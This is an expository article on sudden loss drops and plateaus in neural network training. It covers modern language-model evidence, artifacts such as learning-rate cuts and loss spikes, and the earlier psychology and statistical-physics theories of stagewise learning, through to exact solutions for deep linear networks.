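# Sudden loss drops in neural network training and what they show about learning

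## Training curves and what a sudden drop can mean

A sudden loss drop is a short stretch of neural network training in which the network's error falls much faster than before or after. It often follows a plateau, during which the error barely changes. Many researchers interpret such a drop as the moment when the network acquires a specific computation, such as copying a phrase that appeared earlier in a text. Others think the underlying learning is gradual. The argument depends partly on what a training curve records, and some drops have causes unrelated to new abilities.

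### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers inside it, its weights, which start at random values. During training the network makes predictions for a batch of examples, and a formula condenses the mistakes into one number, the loss. The gradient is the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the loss fastest. The training program moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction and then takes the next batch:

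new weights = old weights − (learning rate × gradient)

Each such update is called a step, the whole procedure is called gradient descent, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. A training curve plots the loss against the number of steps. Four of the six open language models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, trained for 1.1 million steps each. Engineers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training. A number called the seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights, so two runs that differ only in their seeds can turn out differently.

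Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Most current language models are transformers, networks that process all the tokens of a passage through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which determine how much information a given token receives from each of the other tokens. One head may put nearly all its weight on the previous token, while another spreads its weight evenly.

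Training loss measures a network's error on the examples used to adjust its weights, and test loss measures its error on examples held back for checking. In *Loss Knows Best* (2026), a study of networks that process video, training loss falls rapidly on several tasks while test loss stays high or rises. A drop in training loss without a drop in test loss may therefore mean only that the network has memorised its training examples.

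People usually plot the aggregate loss, the mean over all tokens, which can look quite different from the loss on any one token. Suppose a new skill matters for one token in a hundred, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1 within a few steps. The aggregate loss falls by only 0.04, which is easy to miss. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) argues that averaging hides most breakthroughs, meaning sudden improvements in some measured score, in this way. Averaging can also create a plateau, as *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) notes. If scores on easy examples fall while scores on hard ones rise, the mean can stay flat for a while and then rise, even though both groups' scores were changing throughout.

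### Sudden over steps and sudden over size

A training curve plots one network's loss over training steps, while a plot over model size compares many networks, each usually at the end of its training. "Emergence" can refer to a jump in either plot. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) plots performance against model scale. Performance stays near chance up to some threshold and rises well above chance beyond it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, study change over training steps and use "breakthrough", "break", "emergence" and "phase transition" interchangeably, though "phase transition" has a stricter meaning in physics. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), anyone who reports emergence should state what varies, which questions make up the test and how the answers are scored, because changing any of these can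 change the shape of the curve.

A sudden jump during training can also produce a sudden jump across model sizes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated string of digits. Within a run, the probability of the correct digit stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varied from seed to seed, and larger models reached it earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some runs of smaller models never did. If every model trains for the same number of steps, training may end before a small model's jump but after a large model's, and a plot of performance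 against model size will then show a jump too.

Chance can also produce a jump in a plot of performance against model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that on some tasks, runs of the same size split into successes and failures, and the share of successes changes continuously with size. If three runs in ten succeed at one size and eight in ten at the next, a researcher who trains one network per size will probably see a failure followed by a success, and may report a threshold even though only the success rate has changed. A jump between model sizes is therefore poor evidence that any single network learned something suddenly.

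### Drops without a new concept

Even when loss is plotted against training steps, the sharpest drop in the curve may come from the training schedule. Engineers often hold the learning rate high for most of a run and then cut it. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes such a schedule for Mellum 2, a coding model from the software company JetBrains. The rate stays at its peak through two phases of training and then declines to zero over roughly the last 15 percent of the steps. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the loss starts to fall much faster as soon as this kind of cut begins.

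The explanation most often given comes from *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024), which pictures the loss as a landscape with a river at the bottom of a steep valley. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives a version with two weights, x and y:

loss(x, y) = c(y) + ½ a(y) x²

Here y is the position along the river, c(y) the height of the riverbed, x the distance from the river and a(y) the steepness of the banks. Random batches make the gradient noisy, so x keeps bouncing between the banks while y moves slowly downstream. For a small learning rate η and gradient noise of variance σ², the bouncing adds about ησ²/4 to the loss on average. Cutting η to a tenth reduces that term to a tenth, usually long before y has moved far. The resulting drop in loss reveals progress that was made earlier and gradually. *Towards Understanding Momentum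 Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) cites a comparison that fits this picture, in which a run at a constant high rate has a higher loss than a run whose rate declines along a smooth cosine curve, but ends with a lower loss after its rate is finally cut.

A loss drop that follows a cut in the learning rate can still reflect new learning. *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks* (Li, Xu and Zhang, 2025) cites earlier work in which a network learned the easy patterns at a high rate, stalled, and fitted the harder ones once the rate came down. But the timing of such a drop is poor evidence about how the network learns, because the engineer chose when to cut the rate.

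Li and colleagues mainly study another source of steep falls, the loss spike, in which the loss shoots up and then returns to its earlier value. They start with a bowl-shaped loss, λθ²/2, with a single weight θ. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by (1 − ηλ), so θ settles towards zero only if the steepness λ is below 2/η. Above that value, every step overshoots by more than the last. In their experiments, the loss rose when the steepness in the landscape's steepest direction crossed this limit, and fell once the weights reached flatter ground. The loss recovered in far fewer steps than it had first taken to fall from the same value. Li and colleagues explain this by arguing that a spike mostly disturbs the broad, slowly varying part of the network's function, which networks fit fastest.

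Loss spikes are common in large runs. *K2-Horizon* describes one in which the largest model's loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The run resumed from an older checkpoint, and the loss did not spike when the run repeated those steps. A log ordered by time would show a sudden drop in loss when the older weights were restored, but learning would not have caused it.

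A change of data can move the curve just as abruptly. The same model averaged a loss of 0.65 over the last 100 steps of one training stage and 0.51 over the first 100 steps of the next, which used passages four times as long. The K2 Team warns that losses from different stages are not comparable, since both the data and the passage length can change between them. An earlier switch of data had raised the loss from 0.88 to 1.10. Kojic and colleagues saw 16 brief dips in the loss in each training phase. Cutting some long documents into chunks had produced exact duplicates, and a sorting step had put these at about the same place in each of the phase's 16 portions. A secondary loss, which measures how evenly the model spreads work among its sub-networks, also fell noticeably when they moved the run to fewer machines, because of the way their software averages it. A test loss computed in the same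 way on the same held-out text throughout would protect against all of these misleading changes, although a cut in the learning rate would still affect it.

Finally, a sudden drop may be an artifact of how the curve is plotted. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, ordinary learning curves are often close to exponential, changing fast at first and then more and more slowly. For example, a loss of 1 + 4e^(−t/10,000) after t steps falls fastest at the first step and slows from then on. But many published plots use a logarithmic axis for steps, which gives the range from 100 to 1,000 the same width as the range from 10,000 to 100,000. This loss is 4.96 at step 100, 4.62 at step 1,000, 2.47 at step 10,000 and 1.00 at step 100,000, so on a logarithmic axis it looks like a plateau followed by a sudden drop.

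Plotting a curve against training steps can make gradual learning look sudden, because the weights may move further in some steps than in others. Chen and colleagues considered whether this could explain the apparent "epiphany" in their curves. The abrupt changes remained when they replotted the curves against the size of the weights, the distance from the starting weights and the approximate length of the path the weights had travelled.

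### Locating a break

To compare the date of a drop with the date of some internal change, researchers need a rule for dating both. Chen and colleagues wrote one for their study of BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words. For a score f measured over training, and a chosen distance D between measurements:

break(f, D) = the t that maximises [f(t+D) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t−D)]

The first bracket is the gain just after t and the second is the gain just before it, so the formula looks for the point of greatest acceleration. Take six accuracies, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.87, with D = 1:

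| Point | Accuracy | Gain before | Gain after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.02 | −0.13 |

The break is at the third point, the last one before the rise. For a falling loss, the sign in the formula has to be reversed so that it gives the start of the drop instead of the end. With losses of 5.0, 4.9, 4.8, 3.0, 1.5 and 1.3, this changes the result from the fifth point to the third.

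Every curve has a maximum somewhere, so the formula always returns a break. For example, suppose the accuracies are 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.875 and 0.8875, where each gain is half the one before. Nothing sudden happens, yet the formula returns the fifth point, where the slowing is mildest. The formula can date a change already known to be sudden, but to show that a change was sudden, one has to check how large the maximum is compared with the curve's ordinary noise and whether it persists with other values of D and other seeds. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) instead dates breaks by fitting straight segments to the curve. Because such estimates can be noisy, the study repeated six training set-ups with three seeds each, and the dates agreed closely. No method can date a change more finely than the checkpoint spacing allows, and Chen and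 colleagues warn that changes which look simultaneous in their data may have happened one after another.

### The claim and the evidence for it

Some researchers interpret a sudden drop in loss as a sign that the network has learned a computation it did not have before. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* states that sudden drops "reveal the formation of mechanisms". *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) uses a similar idea to define emergence, counting an ability as emergent only if its uneven progress coincides with the learning of some structure behind the data.

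Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a toy task. Given a string of 16 random bits, the network had to output 16 new bits, each of which depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. The aggregate loss went through long plateaus and sharp drops, and the per-token losses showed that the drops came as the network solved individual output bits. At one of these drops, two attention heads went from spreading their weight almost evenly to concentrating it on the right inputs. The researchers could tell which inputs were right because they had written the rule themselves. Nobody knows the correct computation for ordinary language, so the evidence for what a drop means there is less direct.

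The weakest evidence that an internal structure is responsible for an ability is that the structure appears at the same time as the drop. Naomi Saphra, one of the researchers behind the BERT study, argues in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that we should expect this timing if the structure is responsible. The match is stronger evidence when it recurs across training runs with different random seeds. But much else in the network changes during a drop, so the structure may be a by-product.

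Removing components from the finished network gives stronger evidence. If disabling a set of attention heads destroys an ability, the ability depends on them in some way. Saphra objects that a component may matter only because other parts have become entangled with it. Shutting off a neuron might ruin a model's French even if that neuron had no particular role in French. Baherwani and colleagues ran the reverse experiment on Pythia. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after a jump into the checkpoint just before it, and recovered most of the missing performance. This is better evidence than removal alone because it shows that the earlier network lacked little else. But the experiment used saved networks, so it does not show whether the model had to develop those patterns during training to gain the ability.

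The strongest evidence comes from manipulating the mechanism during training. If a structure causes the drop, blocking it should prevent or delay the drop, and supplying it early should bring the drop forward. In the 16-bit task, Baherwani and colleagues biased the attention heads towards the correct inputs from the start, and the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once, so the plateau had been the time it took to find the attention pattern. Manipulation can also show that a plausible explanation is wrong. Saphra points to work in which image classifiers performed better when researchers prevented the formation of neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats, even though these neurons look essential.

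Even this kind of test has a weakness, because the manipulation may also change something closely tied to its target, and that other change may be the real cause. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own test. They targeted the structure as narrowly as they could, and checked that when they changed the point in training at which it formed, the ability still appeared after it.

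## Plateaus and stages in the networks of the 1980s and 1990s

Decades before large language models existed, researchers were asking whether neural networks learn in jumps. Children seem to develop in stages, and psychologists thought a network that did the same might explain why. Physicists were interested because they already had a theory of abrupt changes in matter, and some networks were simple enough for them to apply it by hand.

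### The balance scale

A classic test of developmental stages in children is the balance scale task, which Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget introduced in 1958. A child sees a beam with weights on pegs at various distances from the middle. The experimenter holds the beam still and asks which side would fall, or whether the beam would balance, if it were released. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance and compare the results. Three weights at distance 2 give 6 and two weights at distance 4 give 8, so the side with fewer weights falls.

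*A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (Schapiro and McClelland, 2009) summarises the psychologist Robert Siegler's 1976 claim that children answer balance-scale problems by one of four rules. Under Rule I, a child only counts the weights. Under Rule II, the child also considers distance, but only when the weights are equal. Under Rule III, the child always considers both but has no consistent method when they conflict. Under Rule IV, which only a minority of adolescents and adults use, a person multiplies weight by distance on each side and compares the results, which gives the correct answer. The move from Rule I to Rule II should show up clearly on "distance items", which have equal weights at unequal distances, because a child using Rule I always wrongly says "balance" and a child using Rule II always answers correctly.

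James McClelland's *Parallel distributed processing* (1989) describes a network that learned this task without any built-in rules. It took the number of weights on each side and their distances as input and predicted which side would go down. In the training problems, weight determined the answer more often than distance did. McClelland reported that the network went through the states seen in children "as well as the stage transitions" while learning to represent first one kind of information and then both.

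McClelland's network stored what it had learned in the strengths of its connections. Training changed these a little at a time, and McClelland did not claim that anything inside the network jumped. Schapiro and McClelland argue that such small changes can produce behaviour that looks like a switch between rules. Suppose the influence of distance on the output grows by 0.01 with each pass through the training problems, and the experimenter counts an answer as "left" only when the left side leads by at least 0.3. The network then scores zero on similar distance items for 29 passes and full marks from the thirtieth, although the thirtieth pass changed it no more than any other.

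### A test for true discontinuity

Some psychologists wanted a stricter standard for a stage transition than a steep curve. They found one in catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about systems in which a small, smooth change in conditions can cause a sudden change of state. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise cognitive development*, used it to derive criteria for testing Piaget's claim that development is discontinuous. The model behind the balance scale tests, called the cusp, has a state x that settles where

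x³ − bx = a

If b is negative, x rises smoothly as a rises. If b is 3 and a increases from −3, x rises gradually to −1, which it reaches at a = 2, and then jumps to 2. When a decreases again, x doesn't jump back until a = −2, where it falls from 1 to −2.

This behaviour produces several observable signs, known as catastrophe flags. One is the sudden jump itself. Another is hysteresis, which means that the system switches back at a different point from the one where it switched forward. The system never settles between −1 and 1, which is called the inaccessible region, so measurements from many such systems cluster on either side of it in a bimodal distribution. A fifth flag, divergence, means that the two clusters move further apart as b increases. In the balance scale version, x is the number of correct answers on distance items, a is the ability to take in the difference in distance, and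 b is the number of weights on the scale.

Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, applied such tests to McClelland's network, which is a parallel distributed processing (PDP) network. They repeated the simulations from McClelland's 1989 work and a 1991 follow-up, and found no evidence of stage transitions in the network's performance. Similar analyses of children had found such evidence, so they concluded that networks of this kind could not reproduce an important feature of human development.

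Raijmakers and colleagues ran a second simulation, based on discrimination-shift experiments. In these, a learner first finds out which objects earn a reward, such as black ones of any size, and then the experimenter changes which ones are rewarded. A learner who has grasped that colour matters should adapt easily when the reward switches from black objects to white ones, whereas one who has only linked particular objects to particular responses has to relearn every link. The networks behaved like the second kind of learner, which the researchers took as further evidence that the networks had not acquired rules in Piaget's sense.

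The negative result does not rule out sudden drops in loss. The catastrophe criteria require a break between two stable states, so a network could have a long plateau followed by a very fast but continuous improvement and still fail the test. The second simulation is more relevant to whether a fast improvement means the network has learned a reusable computation, because it tested what the network could do with its knowledge when the task changed.

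Schapiro and McClelland replied thirteen years later. They added random variation to the original network's processing and let it keep learning from its own answers during the test. The extended network showed the same catastrophe flags as children did, even though all its changes were continuous. Learning during the test can produce hysteresis. If the network answers correctly on an item with a large difference in distance, and then strengthens the connections that produced that answer, it may get the next, harder item right when it would have failed it before.

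Schapiro and McClelland also re-examined the evidence that children change suddenly. In 2001, Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas had tested 314 children aged 6 to 10 on a series of nine items in which the difference in distance grew and then shrank. Seven children showed hysteresis, and 26 switched suddenly to correct answers and kept giving them. Another 11 switched forward and back at the same point, which a gradual sensitivity to distance would also produce. In a control series, where only the shade of the weights changed, nine children still showed a sudden jump, so some of the 26 switches may have had nothing to do with distance. The children's scores were bimodal, but divergence did not appear. However, a single test session can catch only children who are about to change, so a theory of real jumps would also predict small numbers. Schapiro and McClelland concede that a few children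 changed by more than their model typically does.

Both sides of the exchange agreed that the original network learned continuously, but they disagreed about whether children do. Raijmakers and colleagues had speculated about other kinds of network, and *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory* (2004) examined one that does have true discontinuities. Small differences in that network's structure put it into distinct regimes, in which it represents a learned category either in one place or across many units. The discontinuity comes from a change in the network's structure, whereas McClelland's network changed only its connection strengths.

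### The symmetric plateau

The clearest early account of a plateau followed by a drop came from physics. Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, studied a "student" network that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. Both have N inputs and a single layer of hidden units, the units between input and output. Each hidden unit has its own list of N weights, which can be treated as a vector. For an input vector ξ, the outputs are

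student(ξ) = Σᵢ g(Jᵢ · ξ)

teacher(ξ) = Σₙ g(Bₙ · ξ)

Here Jᵢ is the weight vector of the student's unit i, Bₙ is that of the teacher's unit n, and g is a smooth S-shaped function. The dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Physicists call this network a soft committee machine, because the output adds up the "votes" of the hidden units. Training is online, which means that the student sees each random example once and adjusts its weights straight away:

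new Jᵢ = Jᵢ + (η/N) × g′(Jᵢ · ξ) × (teacher(ξ) − student(ξ)) × ξ

where η is the learning rate and g′ is the slope of g. The number of examples, divided by N, serves as the clock, and Saad and Solla call it α.

The average error depends only on how the weight vectors line up with each other, so Saad and Solla tracked three sets of overlaps instead of the individual weights, which are too many to analyze by hand. Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ · Bₙ measures how closely a student unit matches a teacher unit, Qᵢₖ = Jᵢ · Jₖ compares two student units, and Tₙₘ = Bₙ · Bₘ compares two teacher units and never changes. With three hidden units in each network and a thousand inputs, this replaces 3,000 changing weights with 15 changing overlaps. When the number of inputs N is very large, the overlaps follow exact differential equations.

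In their main example, both networks have three hidden units, and the teacher's three vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. The overlaps pass through the following values, where the middle column holds for a small learning rate:

| Overlap | Start | Plateau | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unit with "its" teacher unit | near 0 | 0.258 | 1 |
| Student unit with each other teacher unit | near 0 | 0.258 | 0 |
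| Student unit with another student unit | near 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Student unit with itself | 0 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |

On the plateau, each student unit overlaps equally with all three teacher units, so all three student units compute the same thing. The error term in the update rule, teacher(ξ) − student(ξ), is the same for every unit, so two units with identical weights would receive identical corrections and stay identical. At the start, no student unit overlaps noticeably more with one teacher unit than with another, so they all reduce the error by moving towards the sum of the teacher's vectors. Once they get there, the corrections cancel out on average. Saad and Solla call this state the symmetric subspace, since swapping the student's units would change nothing.

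The error on the plateau is 0.0203. By their formula, a student starts with an error of at least 0.5, so the network has removed about 96 percent of its error before its units differ at all. The later drop matters because it takes the error to zero, but it would look small on an ordinary plot of the whole run.

The symmetric state is unstable, like a ball balanced on a ridge. Suppose that one unit's overlap with a particular teacher unit is larger than the plateau value by a tiny amount r, and its overlaps with the others are slightly smaller. Saad and Solla showed that r then grows exponentially. For K hidden units in each network and a small learning rate, it multiplies by e, about 2.7, every time ηα increases by

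τ = (π/2K) × (2K − 1)^(1/2) × (2K + 1)^(3/2)

For three units, τ is about 21.7. At their learning rate of 0.1, differences grow roughly a hundredfold for every 1,000 units of α. They started with random overlaps no larger than 10⁻¹². A difference of that size grows to 10⁻¹⁰ after 1,000 units, 10⁻⁴ after 4,000 and 10⁻² after 5,000. To first order, this growth doesn't change the error, because a student unit loses on the other teacher units what it gains on one. The effect on the error depends on r squared, so the error doesn't visibly change until r is large. Then each student unit quickly aligns with its own teacher unit and the error falls towards zero.

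The common interpretation of sudden drops is partly right in this example. The drop marks a change in what the network computes, since three copies of one unit turn into three units with separate roles. But the change began before the drop. The difference between the units had been growing exponentially throughout the plateau, and would have appeared as a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

The plateau's length depends on the logarithm of the starting difference, and 10⁻¹² is extremely small. Saad and Solla note that random starting overlaps are typically about 1/√N, which is 0.01 for a network with 10,000 inputs. By the same arithmetic, growing from 0.01 to 0.1 would take about 500 units of α instead of 5,500. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) shows that if the student has more units than it needs, and the outputs are scaled to compensate for the difference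 in size, the plateau also lengthens in proportion to the number of student units.

The result also depends on the shape of g. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) reproduced the sharp drop with an S-shaped g. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, each student unit ended up overlapping several teacher units. Student units therefore don't always specialize in one teacher unit each, even in two-layer networks. Later work on deep linear networks found an exact solution for a related kind of plateau.

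### Jumps as the number of examples grows

Physicists also found strictly discontinuous transitions, but these occur as the size of the training set changes, not over training time. In Saad and Solla's online training, the two are equivalent because every step uses a new example. In the other work, physicists studied networks that had finished training on a fixed set of examples, and how their error on new examples depended on the size of that set. Each point on the resulting curve comes from a separate training run, as in a plot over model size, so a jump in the curve does not show that any one network improved suddenly.

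The best-known case is the binary perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights, each +1 or −1, that answers yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum. It learns from examples labeled by a target perceptron of the same kind. Géza Györgyi found in 1990 that its error on new examples drops abruptly to zero once there are enough training examples per weight. Haim Sompolinsky, Naftali Tishby and Sebastian Seung reported the same kind of transition that year in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*. The accepted threshold is 1.245 examples per weight.

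These results relied on methods from physics that mathematicians did not consider rigorous, but proofs soon followed. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Baum and Lyuu, 1991) proved that with at least 2.0821 examples per weight, the chance that any perceptron other than the target fits them all approaches zero as the number of weights grows. *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Lyuu and Rivin, 1992) lowered the figure to 1.448. As the number of weights grows, the expected number of wrong perceptrons that fit every example increases exponentially below this threshold and shrinks towards zero above it.

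A counting argument gives the same 1.448 and explains why the error jumps. About e^(0.423n) perceptrons differ from the target in 15 percent of their weights. Each of them disagrees with the target on about 25 percent of random inputs, so each new example removes about a quarter of those that remain. It takes roughly 1.45n examples to remove them all. Perceptrons that differ in only 1 percent of their weights might seem harder to rule out, but they still disagree with the target on 6 percent of inputs, and there are far fewer of them. They are gone after about 0.85n examples. The student therefore cannot approach the target through better and better approximations, because the best approximations disappear first. When the last of the mediocre ones go, only the target remains. (The true threshold is lower than 1.448 because a few unusual sets of examples inflate the average count.)

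This obstacle disappears if the weights can take any value, because there are always perceptrons arbitrarily close to the target. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, developed this contrast into a general classification of networks. In smooth networks, which have continuous weights and smooth units, the error eventually falls as an inverse power of the number of examples. Non-smooth networks can jump from poor to perfect generalisation if the student can represent the rule exactly.

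The word "eventually" allows for jumps earlier in the curve, and two-layer networks turned out to have them. In *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, Schwarze and Hertz (1993) found a discontinuous drop in error for continuous weights as well as binary ones. In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998) analysed the smooth network that Saad and Solla had used, assuming very noisy training. They found that the error curve has a kink where the hidden units begin to specialise if there are two of them, and a jump if there are three or more.

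For five units, Biehl and colleagues calculated how much data this takes, measured in examples per weight divided by the noise level. A specialised solution first appears at 44.3 and becomes the preferred one at 46.6. But the unspecialised solution remains stable up to 62.8, so a network can stay stuck in it well past the point where a better one exists. They describe these transitions as counterparts of the plateaus in online training, "due to the same inherent symmetries". This is the closest link from the period between jumps as the amount of data grows and drops over training steps.

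Whether a jump occurs also depends on how the network is trained and which units it uses. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022) trained binary perceptrons by adjusting the probability that each weight is +1. With this method, the transition became continuous and moved to about 1.7 examples per weight. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) reports that replacing the S-shaped units with ReLU units also makes the specialisation transition continuous.

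### Obstacles to training, and who expected jumps

People who designed training algorithms saw plateaus mostly as wasted time, so they had little reason to ask what they meant. Saad and Solla themselves write of "trapping" in the symmetric subspace. In their equations, doubling a small learning rate halves the time spent there, but above a rate of about 1.8 for three hidden units, the student can no longer reach the perfect solution. Vicente and Caticha (1997), in *Functional optimization of online algorithms in multilayer neural networks*, derived an update rule that reduces the average error as much as possible with each example. In their simulations, the plateaus were "vastly reduced" compared with ordinary gradient descent. The student's units still had to specialise, so the long plateaus were due more to the training method than to the task.

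By 1997, sudden change in neural networks was familiar enough to physicists for Wolfgang Kinzel to survey it in a plenary talk. Kinzel's *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* explains that competition between training error and entropy, roughly the number of networks that fit equally well, "may lead to discontinuous properties of the neural network". His examples range from single perceptrons to multilayer networks and online training. Physicists therefore expected abrupt changes under conditions they could state, such as binary weights or interchangeable hidden units. Seung and colleagues also said explicitly that smooth networks should end with gradual improvement.

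Among psychologists, McClelland expected gradual learning to produce stage-like behaviour, while Raijmakers and colleagues denied that his kind of network could produce real stages. Neither side expected a discontinuity inside a network trained by small adjustments to its connections.

The physicists' predictions also came from idealised networks with random inputs and a teacher of known design, and practical experience did little to confirm them. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of how error depends on the amount of training data, lists many theoretical phase transitions but few real applications with a distinct plateau partway down the curve. An engineer who knew the theory well could still reasonably have expected a smooth curve from a real network.

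## An exact theory of stepwise learning, 2013 to 2019

James McClelland, whose balance scale network had shown stage-like behaviour, later worked with Andrew Saxe and Surya Ganguli on networks simple enough to solve completely. Their 2013 paper, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived a formula for the whole course of training. The formula produces long plateaus followed by rapid drops in loss, and gives the time of each drop from the training data and the starting weights.

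### How two layers produce a plateau

Their basic network has two layers of weights and is linear, which means that each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights, or matrix:

output = W₂ × W₁ × input

The product of two matrices is a matrix, so a single layer of weights could compute anything this network can. But the two-layer network takes a different path to the solution during training.

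That path depends on the input-output correlations, a table of how strongly each output goes with each input. Singular value decomposition splits this table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs and has a strength, s. If the inputs are living things and the outputs are their properties, one mode might link the contrast between animals and plants to the contrast between moving and having roots.

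Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated with each other. For suitable starting weights, the modes then develop independently, and each behaves like a tiny network with one weight c in the first layer and one weight d in the second. The product a = cd measures how much of the mode the network has learned. The mode contributes ½(s − a)² to the loss, so learning is complete when a reaches s. With a small learning rate, gradient descent changes the two weights at these rates:

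rate of change of c = d(s − a)/T

rate of change of d = c(s − a)/T

Here T is a time constant, which is larger for smaller learning rates. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so when both are tiny, both grow slowly. If they start out equal they stay equal, and their product follows

rate of change of a = 2a(s − a)/T

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that multiplies until it runs short of food. While a is far below s it grows exponentially, and as it approaches s the growth dies away. From a starting value a0, the solution is

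a(t) = s e^(2st/T) / (e^(2st/T) − 1 + s/a0)

Suppose T is 1, a0 is 0.001, and the data contain a mode of strength 4 and a mode of strength 1. A mode reaches half its strength at t = ln(s/a0 − 1)/2s, which is about 1.04 for the strong mode and 3.45 for the weak one. The full course looks like this:

| Time | Strong mode (s = 4) | Weak mode (s = 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
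| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The loss barely moves at first, drops as the strong mode rises, levels off just below 0.5, and then falls again as the weak mode rises. During the first plateau, the strong mode grows from 0.001 to 0.05, but this reduces the loss by less than 3 percent.

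A mode takes ln(81)/(2s) to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its strength, which is about 0.55 for the strong mode and 2.20 for the weak one. This time does not depend on the starting value a0, so lowering a0 from 0.001 to 0.000001 only delays the halfway points, to about 1.90 and 6.91. The drops look sharper only because a plot of the whole run has to fit a longer plateau into the same width. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) proved in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* that the rise's share of the total training time approaches zero as the starting value does, so in this theory a drop is sudden relative to the wait before it.

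A network with one layer of weights has no such plateau. Its learned strength b changes at the rate (s − b)/T, which is fastest at the start. Both modes in the example, starting from zero, would be half learned at t = 0.69. The data and the final solution are the same as before, so the plateau comes from multiplying two small weights, not from any difficulty in learning the mode in pieces. The drop still marks when the network's output comes to reflect a particular mode, but its abruptness doesn't show that the mode can't be partly learned.

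The formula strictly applies only to specially arranged starting weights. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues tested it on networks that started from small random weights, using 32 items with 1,000 features each. The simulated curves stayed close to the formula, with some delay because the modes initially competed. A network with S-shaped hidden units behaved similarly, although the researchers warned that this probably depended on the task.

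For practical reasons, they wanted to make training faster. The length of the plateau depends on how strong the modes are at the start, so they looked for ways to make the modes stronger before training on the task. One way was to train the network first to reproduce its own inputs, which brings the modes close to full strength if the patterns in the inputs match those needed for the task. Like the optimised update rules of the 1990s, this approach treats the plateau as an avoidable delay.

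### Broad distinctions before fine ones

The 2018 paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2019, applied the same mathematics to how children learn about kinds of things. One of its examples uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property, while only the animals can move and only the plants have roots. Each item also has a property of its own, since the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

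If the table contains a 1 for each property an item has and a 0 for each one it lacks, the table splits into four modes. The mode for what all four items share has strength 2.65. The contrast between animals and plants has strength 1.73, and the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have strength 1. With T = 1 and a0 = 0.001 as before, the network has half learned the first mode at about 1.49, the second at about 2.15 and the last two at about 3.45. It separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish because the broader contrast accounts for more of the table.

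Saxe and colleagues showed that this order holds for a whole class of data. They generated each property by a process resembling evolution. The property starts at the root of a family tree with a value of +1 or −1 and has a small chance of flipping along every branch, so items with a recent common ancestor share most of their properties. In such data, broader distinctions always have stronger modes, so a two-layer network learns them first. If every branching point has the same number of branches, the time needed to learn a level of the tree grows roughly exponentially with that level's depth. An earlier simulation of a more complicated, nonlinear network had shown the same sequence, with animals and plants separating first and individual items last.

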